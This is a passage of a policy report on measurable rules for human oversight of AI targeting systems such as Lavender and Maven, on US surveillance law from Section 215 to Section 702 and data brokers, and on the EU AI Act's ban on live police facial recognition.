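| Checking | About 20 seconds each early in the war, mostly to confirm that the target was male | An analyst examines each target independently, another officer approves it, and a commander decides on the strike |
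| Errors | About 10%, which the army knew | No rate given, but the tools reduce errors |

Both sides agree that Lavender exists and that analysts use it to find information about members of armed groups. They disagree about whether it predicts who is a member. The IDF told the Guardian that it has no AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist, but the NZ Herald reported that Lavender gives each person a percentage score for how likely they are to belong to a militant group.

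The two accounts of checking are easier to reconcile, because the military describes its procedures and the officers describe what they report doing. A standing order can require an independent examination, and an officer with a long queue may still spend only 20 seconds on each name. Records of when each analyst opened and approved a file would settle much of the disagreement. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* judged that the evidence suggested the military put speed ahead of accuracy, but acknowledged that outsiders cannot fully test the claims without access to the systems.

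A ban on autonomous weapons would probably not have applied even if every allegation is true. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* itself says that Israel was not relying on fully autonomous weapons in Gaza.

### Maven and the Iran campaign

The American counterpart, the Maven Smart System, grew out of a Pentagon project begun in 2017 and is built by the data company Palantir. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains how an operator uses it. A computer-vision model finds a possible target in live drone or satellite video and draws a yellow box around it. The operator selects the box, compares the aircraft or missiles that could reach the target by time, distance and fuel, and orders the strike in the same program. Staff used to move such detections by hand between eight or nine systems.

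A language model, so far Anthropic's Claude, answers analysts' questions and looks for patterns across thousands of detections. Defense One (2026) cautions that Claude is one part of the larger system, so describing the Iran strikes as a chatbot's choices would be misleading.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by a serving Air Force officer, puts the American total at more than 1,000 targets in the first day and more than 13,000 in 38 days. *AI at war in Iran* (Harding, 2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, confirmed that they were using AI tools and said a human always makes the final decision.

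The number of those targets that the software proposed is less certain. CSIS says that US forces used Maven to "help strike" the first thousand, which could mean anything from finding a target to assigning an aircraft. The Decoder goes further and says the system suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. In March, Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) found the system's exact role unclear, and Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the Pentagon and Palantir had declined to comment on its performance.

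On the first day, a missile strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that it killed 156 civilians, including 120 children; other counts differ slightly. *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe the United States had committed a war crime there. The US government has not formally accepted responsibility, though Cooper testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

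Most reporting attributes the strike to old data. According to Just Security, the Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the building as part of a military installation, and officers reportedly prepared coordinates from that label without checking current imagery. An analyst had noticed in 2019 that the building's use had changed. A letter from Senator Kaine's office (2026) complains that nobody acted on the warning and that officials kept revalidating the school as a military target.

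AI's role in the strike is disputed. O'Connor cites media reports of over-reliance on AI, while Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* attributes the error to people. The dispute does not matter under a rule that requires only human approval of the target, because people had approved the school repeatedly over several years.

### Whether the software improves precision

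Armed forces reply that these tools help them obey the law, because an analyst who can see all the relevant intelligence on one screen can better verify a target, as the duty of precautions requires. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, told an interviewer that analysts once spent 97% of their time assembling data and 3% analysing it. The IDF makes a similar argument for Lavender.

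People also make terrible mistakes without AI. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) recalls an American strike on an Afghan medical facility in 2015 that killed at least 42 people, and another American strike in 2021 that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, engineers made dozens of changes to Maven after Minab so that it can flag inconsistent intelligence and help analysts determine whether a building is civilian. Such a tool might have caught the school's wrong label, but it cannot correct the military's source databases, where the label would remain until a person changed it.

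The argument is plausible, but there is little public evidence that the tools have reduced civilian harm. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, looked at Somalia, where American forces introduced Maven's computer vision in December 2017. Airwars counted 64 alleged American strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before, and 153 alleged strikes and at least 79 deaths in the two years after, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). On these counts, civilian deaths per strike rose from about 0.39 to 0.52.

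These figures make it hard to cite Somalia as proof of greater precision, but they do not show that Maven caused the increase. President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities" shortly before, which changed the rules for strikes there, and the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. In older Pentagon data, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in bad conditions, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to figures that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times recounts. CSIS reports that the platform has improved greatly since then.

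One early case shows why a human decision may add little once software has directed attention to a target. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Shabibi identifies the men inside as farm labourers on their way home. Two died and the third lost an arm. The US military rejected the survivor's claim.

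### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion too readily. Its opposite, *algorithm aversion*, is the tendency to distrust software even when it performs well. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested for both in a military setting. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, and examined how advice from an AI system or a human analyst affected their answers. They also varied how competent the adviser sounded and measured how much each person knew about AI.

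People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most inclined to defer to it, and this bias levelled off among those who knew most. People's responses also depended on how hard the task was and how competent the adviser sounded.

If officers behave similarly, a short introductory course could make them trust a targeting system more than they should. But the participants were members of the public, and they did not face a queue of several hundred targets or the consequences of killing someone. The experiment is good evidence that deference varies with training and presentation, but it cannot be used to estimate the share of bad targets that a professional reviewer would catch.

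### The arithmetic of review

The time available for each target depends on how many recommendations there are and how many people may approve them. CSIS describes an Army exercise in which a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. Twenty reviewers on 12-hour shifts have a combined 240 hours a day, or 864,000 seconds. The table shows how much time that allows per target at three workloads, first for all 20 reviewers and then for a cell in which only two people have authority to approve.

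| Recommendations a day | 20 reviewers | 2 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 36 minutes each | 3.6 minutes each |
| 1,000 | 14.4 minutes each | 86 seconds each |
| 5,000 | 2.9 minutes each | 17 seconds each |

CSIS estimated that the Iran campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day. The first row falls within that range, and the second matches the campaign's opening day. The third assumes the fivefold increase in speed that an American official attributed to language models, with no extra staff. All three rows are generous because they assume that reviewers do nothing else and that one person's approval is enough. However, planners can review many targets before a war starts, so reviews don't always have to keep pace with strikes.

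A thousand targets a day therefore does not force anyone to decide in 20 seconds, and neither did Lavender's reported list of 37,000 names. One officer spending 20 seconds on each name would finish the list in about 206 hours, or 17 twelve-hour shifts. With 15 minutes for each name, 20 officers working the same shifts would finish in about 39 days. If the officers' account is right, the army could have made a longer check but chose not to.

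The number of wrong targets approved for strikes equals the number of recommendations, times the software's error rate, times the share of errors that reviewers miss. With 1,000 recommendations and the 10% error rate alleged for Lavender, 100 targets are wrong. If reviewers catch half of them, 50 are still approved, and if they catch 90%, 10 are. More recommendations can mean more wrong targets even when the software becomes more accurate. Before review, 100 recommendations with a 10% error rate include 10 wrong targets, while 1,000 with a 5% rate include 50.

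The share of errors that reviewers catch depends on what they check as well as how long they spend. If they check only that a target is male, they can catch a woman the software listed by mistake, but not a man it wrongly linked to Hamas. A second reviewer who also catches half the errors would cut 50 errors to 25, but only if the two reviewers' misses are independent. If both rely on the database that lists a school as a naval facility, the second will miss that error too.

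### What a rule could measure

Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have so little time to review targets that "meaningful human control" is increasingly difficult. A rule could set a minimum time per decision, which the software can log automatically. Two auditors with the log would agree on whether a unit had complied. But the unit could also comply by leaving each file open on a screen for five minutes while its officers did something else. A minimum average time would be even easier to satisfy, because a few long reviews can offset hundreds of short ones. The log would have to record every decision separately and show which documents the officer opened.

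The information shown to the officer matters more in cases like Minab. A rule could require the screen to show the source and date of each piece of intelligence, a recent image of the site and any objection an analyst has raised. The NZ Herald reported that intelligence reports to senior Israeli leaders did not indicate whether a human analyst or a machine had produced them. An inspector could check for each required item. But a developer can place the objection behind three menus, and an official can renew the date on a piece of intelligence without looking at the building again. An entry such as "Revalidated in January" should count only if the record names the new evidence.

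The rejection rate is a useful warning sign because officers can't have caught more errors than the number of recommendations they rejected. If 10% of recommendations are wrong and officers reject 0.5% of all recommendations, they have caught at most one in twenty of the errors. The same rejection rate would be reasonable if only one recommendation in 200 were wrong, so an auditor also needs an independent estimate of the error rate. A minimum rejection rate would be a poor rule because a unit could meet it by having the software add obviously bad recommendations for officers to reject, or by rejecting good ones at the end of the month.

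Planted test cases measure detection more directly. A supervisor would add false targets to the queue, such as a clinic with an outdated military label, count how many the reviewers stop, and remove the rest. If reviewers stop all of 29 randomly chosen cases, an auditor can be 95% confident that they catch at least 90% of errors of that kind, because reviewers who catch 90% would stop all 29 less than 5% of the time. The test is worthless if the planted cases are easy or reviewers know when to expect them. Auditors would also have to count the valid targets that reviewers reject, or a reviewer could pass by rejecting everything. If reviewers approve a planted target, it could lead to a real strike, so the system needs to reliably block the release of weapons against it.

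None of these measures shows whether the people who approved a real target were right. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". Comparing a random sample of strikes with later evidence from the ground would give the error rate needed for the other measures. A military could appear to meet that requirement too, by sampling only strikes on remote bases or by dismissing reports from local witnesses. It also controls the logs, test results and investigations. Nearly nine months after the Minab strike, the Pentagon had not released its findings.

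## United States limits on bulk surveillance

American law has no general ban on mass surveillance. Congress, presidents and courts have limited it through laws and rules that use narrower terms, such as "relevant", "bulk" and "query". Most of these terms govern how an agency obtains data rather than what it does with the data afterwards. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon relies on some of the same laws.

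### How "relevant" came to cover nearly every call

Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 let the government demand "tangible things", such as business records, that were relevant to an authorised terrorism investigation. In June 2013 The Guardian published a secret order under this section, which Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), had leaked. The order directed Verizon to produce call records "every day, on all telephone calls", according to ZwillGen's *Second Circuit Finds Bulk Telephony Metadata Collection Program Exceeds Patriot Act Authority*. The records showed which numbers had called each other, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. According to the Second Circuit's decision in *American Civil Liberties Union v. Clapper* (2015), the NSA combined them in one database.

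The government conceded that most of these records had no direct connection to terrorism. It argued that the whole set was still relevant because analysts needed to search everyone's records to find a suspect's unknown contacts. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC), whose judges hear the government's surveillance applications in secret, had accepted this reasoning for years.

On 7 May 2015 the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, rejected the government's reading of "relevant". Steptoe's *Second Circuit Declares NSA's Bulk Phone Data Collection Unlawful* quotes the judges, who described the government's position as a claim that the records might help the NSA "at some unknown time in the future". They held that Congress had not authorised such a programme and, as the American Society of International Law notes, left the constitutional question undecided. Almost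 any record could turn out to be useful one day, so the government's reading would also have covered every bank statement and hotel bill in the country. Two people checking requests against it would have agreed with each other, but only because every request would have passed.

In its ruling, the court established what "relevant" could not mean but gave no test for relevance. Later that year, it wrote that Congress had "endorsed our understanding" of the term by banning bulk collection of phone records. Emptywheel's blog post *The Second Circuit Attempts to Reassert Its Non-Definition of Relevant* (2015) calls that understanding a non-definition. Congress had not defined the word either; it kept "relevant" and added a second condition.

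### The specific selection term

The USA FREEDOM Act of June 2015 prohibits bulk collection under Section 215 and requires each request to use a "specific selection term". For call records, the term must identify a person, an account or a device. The NSA ended the bulk programme that November. After that, the phone companies kept the records, and the NSA normally needed a court order for each target, based on reasonable suspicion of a link to international terrorism.

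This condition is close to a specification, since two lawyers would agree that a ten-digit phone number identifies a device and that "Verizon" does not. But the term limits only where a search starts. An order also covered the phones in contact with the target's phone (the first "hop") and the phones in contact with those (the second). In its report for 2017, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) gives the example of a target whose phone leads to six others over two hops. If each of the six linked pairs exchanges 500 calls, and the companies produce a record for each end of every call, one target yields 6 × 500 × 2 = 6,000 records.

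The real totals were far larger. The table gives ODNI's figures for call records. For comparison, it also includes recent figures for other business records from ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026).

| Power and year | Targets | What the government received |
|---|---|---|
| Call records, 2016 | 42 | 151,230,968 records |
| Call records, 2017 | 40 | 534,396,285 records |
| Business records, 2024 | 5 | 63,260 phone numbers, email addresses and similar identifiers |
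| Business records, 2025 | 3 | 268,369 such identifiers |

The 2017 total averages 13.4 million call records per target, up from 3.6 million the year before. The number of people involved was much smaller, but nobody outside the agencies can say by how much. ODNI counted duplicates and had no technical means of isolating the distinct phone numbers. If each target had 100 contacts, and each contact had 100 more, an order would reach 10,100 other phones, with about 1,300 records for each. Forty such orders would reach about 400,000 phones.

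Just Security's *The Intel Community's Annual Transparency Report Raises More Questions Than It Answers* said the increase might mean the reform was not working as Congress intended. SC Magazine's *NSA collected 530 million calls and texts in 2017* reported that an ODNI spokesman attributed it to yearly changes in the number of approved selection terms and in how much data phone companies keep. Both may be right. The total does not show that the NSA broke the rule, because the act limits the terms used to begin a search but not the number of records returned.

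The NSA suspended the call-records programme in 2019 and deleted the data it had gathered, and the legal authority for the programme expired in March 2020. A narrower power to demand other business records remains. The law still prohibits using it for bulk acquisition, but its use against only three targets produced 268,369 identifiers in 2025.

### The legal meanings of "collection" and "bulk"

Pentagon rules from 1982 treated electronic data as "collected" only once someone had processed it into intelligible form. An agency could therefore store an intercepted message for years without having collected it. James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, used the word in a similar way in 2013, when he compared collection to taking a book off a library shelf and reading it.

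The Pentagon's 2016 manual on intelligence activities closed most of this gap. Information now counts as collected when a Pentagon intelligence agency receives it, whether or not the agency keeps it. The definition still excludes information that an employee views in an outside database without copying, saving or using it. An analyst with a login to a data broker's website might therefore browse location records without "collecting" any. An AI agent that searches the same site and returns only a conclusion is harder to classify, because someone would have to decide whether the agent had "used" the records.

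U.S. rules also define "bulk" more narrowly than the word suggests. President Obama's Presidential Policy Directive 28 of 2014 defined bulk collection as acquiring large quantities of signals intelligence "without the use of discriminants", such as identifiers or selection terms. President Biden's Executive Order 14086, which replaced most of the directive in 2022, keeps nearly the same definition. Recording every call in a small country is therefore bulk collection, but recording the calls of 350,000 listed numbers is not, even if it yields more calls. Neither text limits how many people a discriminant may match.

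Neither text bans bulk collection. Under the 2022 order, agencies must prefer targeted collection but may use bulk data for six purposes, including countering terrorism, espionage and cyberattacks. The president can add purposes, and can keep an addition secret if publishing it would endanger national security. An outsider checking compliance might therefore not know all the permitted uses.

### Foreign targets, American messages

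Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which Congress added in 2008, is a targeted programme under these definitions, although many people would call it mass surveillance. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) approves categories of intelligence and a set of procedures once a year, but does not approve each target. Agencies pick foreigners abroad whom they expect to have foreign intelligence, and American companies must hand over the messages linked to those people's phone numbers or email addresses.

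ODNI estimates that the Section 702 programme had 349,823 targets in 2025, 20% more than in 2024. The parts of FISA that require an individual court order based on probable cause covered 606 targets that year. ODNI states that Section 702 does not permit bulk collection, which is correct under the legal definition of the term because every target has a selector.

The main protections depend on who counts as a "US person". FISA's definition covers citizens, lawful permanent residents, companies incorporated in the United States, and associations with a substantial number of members who are citizens or permanent residents. A student in Ohio on a visa is not a US person. Agencies still may not target her there under Section 702, because targets must also be abroad. But if she writes to a target, an analyst can search the stored messages for her name without the extra approvals required to search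 for her American roommate's name.

If a target in Istanbul emails a cousin in Detroit, the agency obtains the exchange. Lawyers call the collection of the cousin's messages "incidental", although agencies know it will happen whenever an American corresponds with a target. A fact sheet from House Intelligence Committee Democrats describes it as a limit that the programme captures an American's information only if a target is talking to or about that person. This limits how Americans' data can be collected, but not how much. ODNI counts the foreign targets but does not estimate the number of Americans whose messages are collected. If each target wrote to just two different Americans, the databases would hold messages from about 700,000 Americans.

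A "query" is a search of messages the government already holds. ODNI says that queries "do not result in any additional data being collected". Rules about collection therefore do not cover queries, and Congress has had to write separate rules for them. An analyst must have a specific factual basis for believing that the search will retrieve foreign intelligence. The FBI can search only the data from targets relevant to its open national security investigations, about 3% of all targets in 2025. The agencies generally do not need a warrant to search these messages for an American.

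Officials and critics disagree about whether this step should require a warrant. Officials argue that the government obtained the messages lawfully and that searching them is an efficient way to review them. Critics respond that the cousin in Detroit becomes the subject of the investigation only when an agent searches for her name, and that no judge has considered whether there is a good reason to read her messages.

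### What oversight found

Between 2020 and early 2022, FBI staff ran more than 278,000 searches that broke the rules, according to the reference article *FBI Section 702 query violations*. They searched for information about Black Lives Matter protesters, participants in the 6 January attack on the Capitol, donors to a congressional campaign, journalists and crime victims. The FISC called the violations "persistent and widespread". The public learned of them in 2023, when the government declassified court documents.

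In April 2024 Congress renewed Section 702 for two years and tightened the FBI's procedures. Staff must now write down a justification for each search on an American and get approval from a supervisor or lawyer. The Justice Department must audit every such search within 180 days. An auditor can easily check whether the justification and approval exist, but whether a search was "reasonably likely" to retrieve foreign intelligence remains a matter of judgment.

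The number of search terms associated with Americans that the FBI used has fallen sharply. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) gives an FBI figure of 119,383 for 2022. ODNI's next three annual counts are 57,094, 5,518 and 7,413. More than half of the drop came before the 2024 law, which partly codified changes the FBI had already begun.

These figures are inexact. ODNI counts each distinct search term once, however often an agent uses it, and one American may account for ten terms. When the FBI runs 50 terms in a batch and one concerns an American, ODNI counts all 50. Goitein (2026), a critic of the programme at the Brennan Center for Justice, told Congress in January that the FBI had failed to track all its searches, so the real number may be much higher. The decline is still good evidence that the FBI changed its practice, because a counting problem would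 have to be very large to explain a fall of more than 90%.

The government can also point out that the FISC sometimes rejects its requests. In February 2025 the court refused to approve a new category of Section 702 surveillance, aimed at the drug trade, until the NSA and CIA strengthened their written protections for Americans. It approved the revised version in April. ODNI reports that from 2023 to 2025 the FBI opened no non-national-security investigations of Americans based on Section 702 data.

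Officials also argue that the programme is valuable. NPR's *A key US spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (2026) reports their claim that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it. A 2023 House Intelligence Committee report quotes President Trump's statement that it "unquestionably saved American lives". These claims support keeping the programme, but they do not show whether its limits work, since a useful database can still be misused. Public court cases have added little scrutiny. Between 2023 and 2025, the government gave no criminal defendant the formal notice that it intended to use Section 702 information, which would have allowed a challenge.

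ODNI's newest figures are relevant to the debate over requiring warrants. Of the 7,413 search terms the FBI used in the latest year, at least 3,934 concerned someone who was already a target or subject of an FBI investigation. Agents might be able to show a judge probable cause for some of these. Another 786 were mainly meant to protect the person searched for, such as a possible victim of foreign hackers. A warrant based on suspicion would be a poor fit for those cases, but Congress could allow such searches without a warrant if the person consents or in an emergency.

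### The lapse of June 2026

Section 702 came up for renewal in April 2026. House leaders failed to pass a five-year extension and then an 18-month one, according to Michigan Public (2026), and Congress passed a stopgap until 30 April. On 29 April the House voted 235 to 191 to extend the law for three years, as ABC News' *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate* (2026) reports. The bill increased criminal penalties for abuse and required further written statements from the FBI, but did not require a warrant. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the Senate declined to take it up, and both chambers passed a further 45-day extension instead.

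Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, who wants a warrant requirement, supported the second stopgap in return for a promise to seek the declassification of a FISC opinion of 17 March. The senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee agreed to ask the government to declassify it, according to Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026). Seven weeks later the government had still not published the opinion, so most members of Congress had to consider the programme's future without a public account of the court's latest findings.

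On 5 June, Republicans who wanted changes helped block the reauthorization of Section 702 in a procedural Senate vote (Roll Call, *FISA reauthorization stalls in early-morning Senate vote*, 2026). On 11 June the House rejected another short extension, and the law lapsed the next day. Surveillance continued because a transition clause keeps existing orders in force until they expire (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal*, 2026). The Brennan Center calculates that they will expire on 17 March 2027. After that, the government will generally need a separate order for each target whose messages it wants from American companies.

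The lapse also repealed the protections in Sections 703 and 704, which required a court order to target Americans abroad. Two Republican committee chairmen had urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. Such an order could replace some limits set by Congress with limits that a president can rewrite.

By late November, Congress was considering whether to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reported that the leading Democrats on the two intelligence committees wanted to renew before the new Congress began. Wyden opposed renewal without major reforms. On 12 November, more than 25 civil society groups had urged Congress not to add the measure without a proper debate. They asked for a warrant requirement and an end to the "data broker loophole",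 which lets the government buy personal information that it might otherwise need a court order to obtain.

### Data that agencies buy

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of a person's location history from a phone company. Data brokers sell similar records gathered from phone apps. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Wyden that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant to buy such records. The Supreme Court has not ruled on that question. A privacy statute limits when phone and internet companies can give customer records to the government, but it generally does not cover brokers that got their data from apps.

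Purchases also fall outside most of the terms defined above. An agency that buys records does not compel anyone to produce them, so it needs no selection term. Records bought from a commercial seller are arguably not signals intelligence, in which case the executive order's limits on "bulk" do not apply, even to a file covering every phone in Texas. Purchased records are not Section 702 data either, so the queries that ODNI reports do not include searches of them.

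Advertisers, hedge funds and foreign governments can buy the same files as American agencies, so defenders of the agencies' purchases argue that it would be odd to forbid only those agencies to look at them. This is a good argument for restricting the sale of the data to anyone, but a weaker one for leaving agencies free to use it, because agencies can arrest people or put them on a watch list and advertisers cannot.

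In April 2024 the House voted 219 to 199 to pass the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have required a court order for many such purchases. The Senate never voted on it. Internal rules provide some protection. Pentagon agencies must follow procedures on keeping and searching Americans' information, and in May 2024 ODNI issued a framework for handling sensitive commercial data. An auditor inside government could check whether an agency had followed these rules, but the executive branch wrote them and can change them.

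### When software does the analysis

The location data an agency buys usually identifies phones by advertising IDs instead of names, but software can attach names by matching each phone's overnight address to property records. The agency acquires nothing new when it does this, so rules about collection do not apply.

The querying rules for Section 702 govern use, but they are written for an analyst who enters a search term, for which ODNI's examples are phone numbers, email addresses and names. Suppose an analyst instead tells an AI model to read every stored message and list people who seem to be in financial trouble and might be open to recruitment by a foreign power. The model could list 500 Americans even though nobody entered an American's name. One lawyer might call this a single query that is far too broad. Another might argue that it used no US-person term, in which case it would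 add nothing to ODNI's count.

Congress could remove the ambiguity by requiring agencies to count the people whose information a system examines or singles out, as well as the terms an analyst enters. The agencies would have to log the instructions they give a model and the names it returns. Officials would still have to decide whether a model "examines" everyone whose messages it processes or only those it reports. In this example, the two counts could differ by hundreds of thousands of people.

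## The European Union's ban on live facial recognition by police

The EU's AI Act restricts a particular kind of search, whereas American surveillance law mostly limits how an agency obtains data. Article 5(1)(h) prohibits police from using "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces, with three exceptions. The main target is live facial recognition, in which software compares faces on a camera feed with a watchlist as people walk past.

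The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. In June 2023, the European Parliament wanted a ban without exceptions, but the deal negotiators reached that December departed from its position, according to Biometric Update's *Real-time remote biometrics banned in EU with final green light*.

### Five conditions

A search falls under the ban only if it meets five conditions. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain them, but only the EU's Court of Justice can issue binding interpretations of the Act.

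- *Remote biometric identification:* software compares people's faces, voices, gait or other features with a database to establish who they are, without their active involvement.
- *Use:* police must actually run the search. Selling the system or installing cameras capable of it is not a breach.
- *Real time:* capture, comparison and identification happen "without any significant delay".
- *Publicly accessible space:* an undetermined number of people can enter the place, even if they need a ticket.
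- *Law enforcement:* police, or someone acting on their behalf, run the search to deal with crime or threats to public security.

The table gives the Commission's view of several hard cases.

| Case | Banned? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An airport gate compares a traveller's face with their passport photo | No | A one-to-one check verifies an identity the traveller has claimed |
| Police identify a suspect in a chat room | No | An online space is not a physical space |
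| A shopping mall looks for known shoplifters on its own behalf | No | This is not law enforcement |
| The mall does the same on behalf of the police | Yes | Shoplifting is not a permitted purpose |
| Police search a concert recording after the concert | No | The search is not in real time |
| An officer covertly photographs someone and searches a database at once | Possibly | It depends on the circumstances |

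A practice marked "no" in the table may still be unlawful. The EU's general data protection law, the GDPR, applies to the mall, and the Dutch data protection authority warned a supermarket that used live facial recognition against shoplifters.

If the Pentagon were in Europe, these definitions would settle part of the argument about face-matching cameras at its entrance. The Commission gives the example of a nuclear plant where people step up to an obvious camera to gain entry. If the system refuses someone and then checks them against a terrorist watchlist, the check is not "remote", because the person took an active part. Identification by a camera that filmed everyone approaching would be remote, even if a sign warned them about it.

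The time limit is less clear. The Commission considers a delay significant at least when the person has probably left the place where the camera recorded them. This test works for a concert, but people pass a metro barrier in seconds. If police ran every search there two minutes late, one checker could call the searches retrospective because the passengers had left the barrier, while another could call them live because officers could still stop those passengers on the platform. The Act counts "limited short delays" as real time to prevent such evasion, but it doesn't specify how long they can be. A fixed period, such as 24 hours, would settle the disagreement, although it would also cover some searches made too late to follow anyone.

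### Three permitted purposes

Police may search live only when it is "strictly necessary" for one of three purposes:

- to find specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or missing people
- to prevent a "specific, substantial and imminent" threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack that is present or foreseeable
- to locate or identify someone suspected of an offence listed in Annex II of the Act, if national law sets a maximum sentence of at least four years for it.

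Annex II lists 16 kinds of offence, including terrorism, murder, rape, drug trafficking and armed robbery. Checkers can easily apply most of this list. In one of the Commission's examples, police have witness descriptions of a burglar and plan to search a defined neighbourhood over a single weekend. Using live facial recognition for this search would still be illegal because burglary is not on the list. "Environmental crime" is a looser category, and the four-year test can make an offence eligible in one country but not in another.

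Police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a "specifically targeted individual". The Commission would let them scan a festival for a man wanted for drug trafficking if they had his photograph and reason to believe he would be there, but not in the general hope of finding wanted criminals. An article on Verfassungsblog, a legal blog, argues that "targeted" is vague and could cover people who are not formally suspects. The Commission's own reading partly supports this concern, because it allows police to load a whole terrorist group into the database if they know the group plans an attack but not who will carry it out.

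Police searching for one person have to scan everyone who passes the cameras. If 50,000 people pass and the software wrongly flags one in a thousand, it produces about 50 false alerts. The Act therefore forbids any decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on a match. Its rules for high-risk AI systems also generally require two trained people to confirm the identification.

### From authorisation to annual report

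An exception applies in a member state only once that state has passed a law adopting it. Without such a law, police there may not use live recognition even to look for a kidnapped child. A state may choose some of the purposes and offences, or none, but it cannot add any. It must notify the Commission of its law within 30 days of adopting it.

Where national law permits police to use live facial recognition, the police force must assess the system's effects on fundamental rights and register it in an EU database. It also needs approval from a court or an independent administrative authority before each use. The approval must limit the time, the area and the people sought. The Commission considers that the area should not normally be a whole city, and that a prosecutor who supervises the investigation is not independent enough to give this approval.

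In an emergency, police can start first and request approval within 24 hours. The Commission counts the 24 hours from when the cameras are on and the software makes its first comparison. If that happens at 6 p.m. on Friday, police have until 6 p.m. on Saturday to make the request. An operation lasting one evening could therefore be over before a judge hears about it. If the judge refuses, police must stop at once and delete the images, the results and any watchlist they built for that search.

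After each use, police notify the data protection authority and the market surveillance authority, which enforces the AI Act. Both regulators report to the Commission every year on how many requests the courts or other authorities decided and with what result, and the Commission must publish annual totals. However, police register their systems in a non-public part of the EU database, and the published reports leave out sensitive operational details, which could include locations.

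### One march, searched live and the next day

Suppose 20,000 people march through a city past police cameras. The organiser did not notify the authorities, which in this country is an offence carrying up to six months in prison. Police also have good reason to believe that a murder suspect is in the crowd.

| Question | During the march | The next day |
|---|---|---|
| May police search for the organiser? | No, the offence is not in Annex II | Article 5 does not forbid it |
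| May police search for the murder suspect? | Yes, if national law allows it and a court or independent authority approves | Article 5 does not forbid it |
| When must police request approval? | Beforehand, or within 24 hours in an emergency | Beforehand or within 48 hours, but not for the initial identification of a potential suspect |

The 48-hour rule for later searches comes from Article 26(10), one of the Act's rules for high-risk systems. Biometric Update's *EU lawmaker* reports that Svenja Hahn, a German member of the European Parliament, called the treatment of later searches a loophole because police could make them without a court's approval.

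If police search the footage half an hour after recording it, while the march is still going on, the search is live for the people who stayed but arguably retrospective for a woman who went home after ten minutes. Police cannot know who has left until they have identified the people in the footage, so to be safe they would have to treat the whole search as live.

Other European law restricts the next-day search. The EU's directive on police data allows biometric processing only where "strictly necessary", and the Commission doubts that identifying a protester in this way would qualify. It cites *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), in which the European Court of Human Rights found that using facial recognition on a demonstrator, both live and afterwards, was disproportionate because there was no risk to public order or transport safety. The *Shadow Evaluation Report* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital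 rights groups, found that all five member states it studied had copied the phrase "strictly necessary" into national law, but the phrase does not tell an officer when a search meets that standard.

One reason to treat live searches more strictly is that police can stop someone within minutes of a match, which leaves little time to notice a mistake. But the timing matters much less if the aim is to list everyone who attended a march. Someone who expects the police to identify her the next day has nearly as much reason to stay at home as someone who expects them to identify her during the march.

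### Scraped faces and excluded agencies

Article 5(1)(e) separately bans AI systems that build or expand facial recognition databases through "untargeted scraping" of face images from the internet or CCTV footage. Scraping means collecting material automatically. The ban applies to both police and private companies, covers both selling and using a scraping tool for this purpose, and has no exception for serious crime.

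The Commission counts a search as targeted if it seeks images of one named person or of a group defined in advance. A company cannot avoid the ban by scraping one group after another until it has collected nearly everyone. The ban does not cover voice recordings, or databases that companies completed before February 2025 and have not expanded by scraping since, although data protection law applies to both. In the march example, police might breach this ban without making a live search if they used AI the next day to extract every face from the footage and kept the faces in a searchable database.

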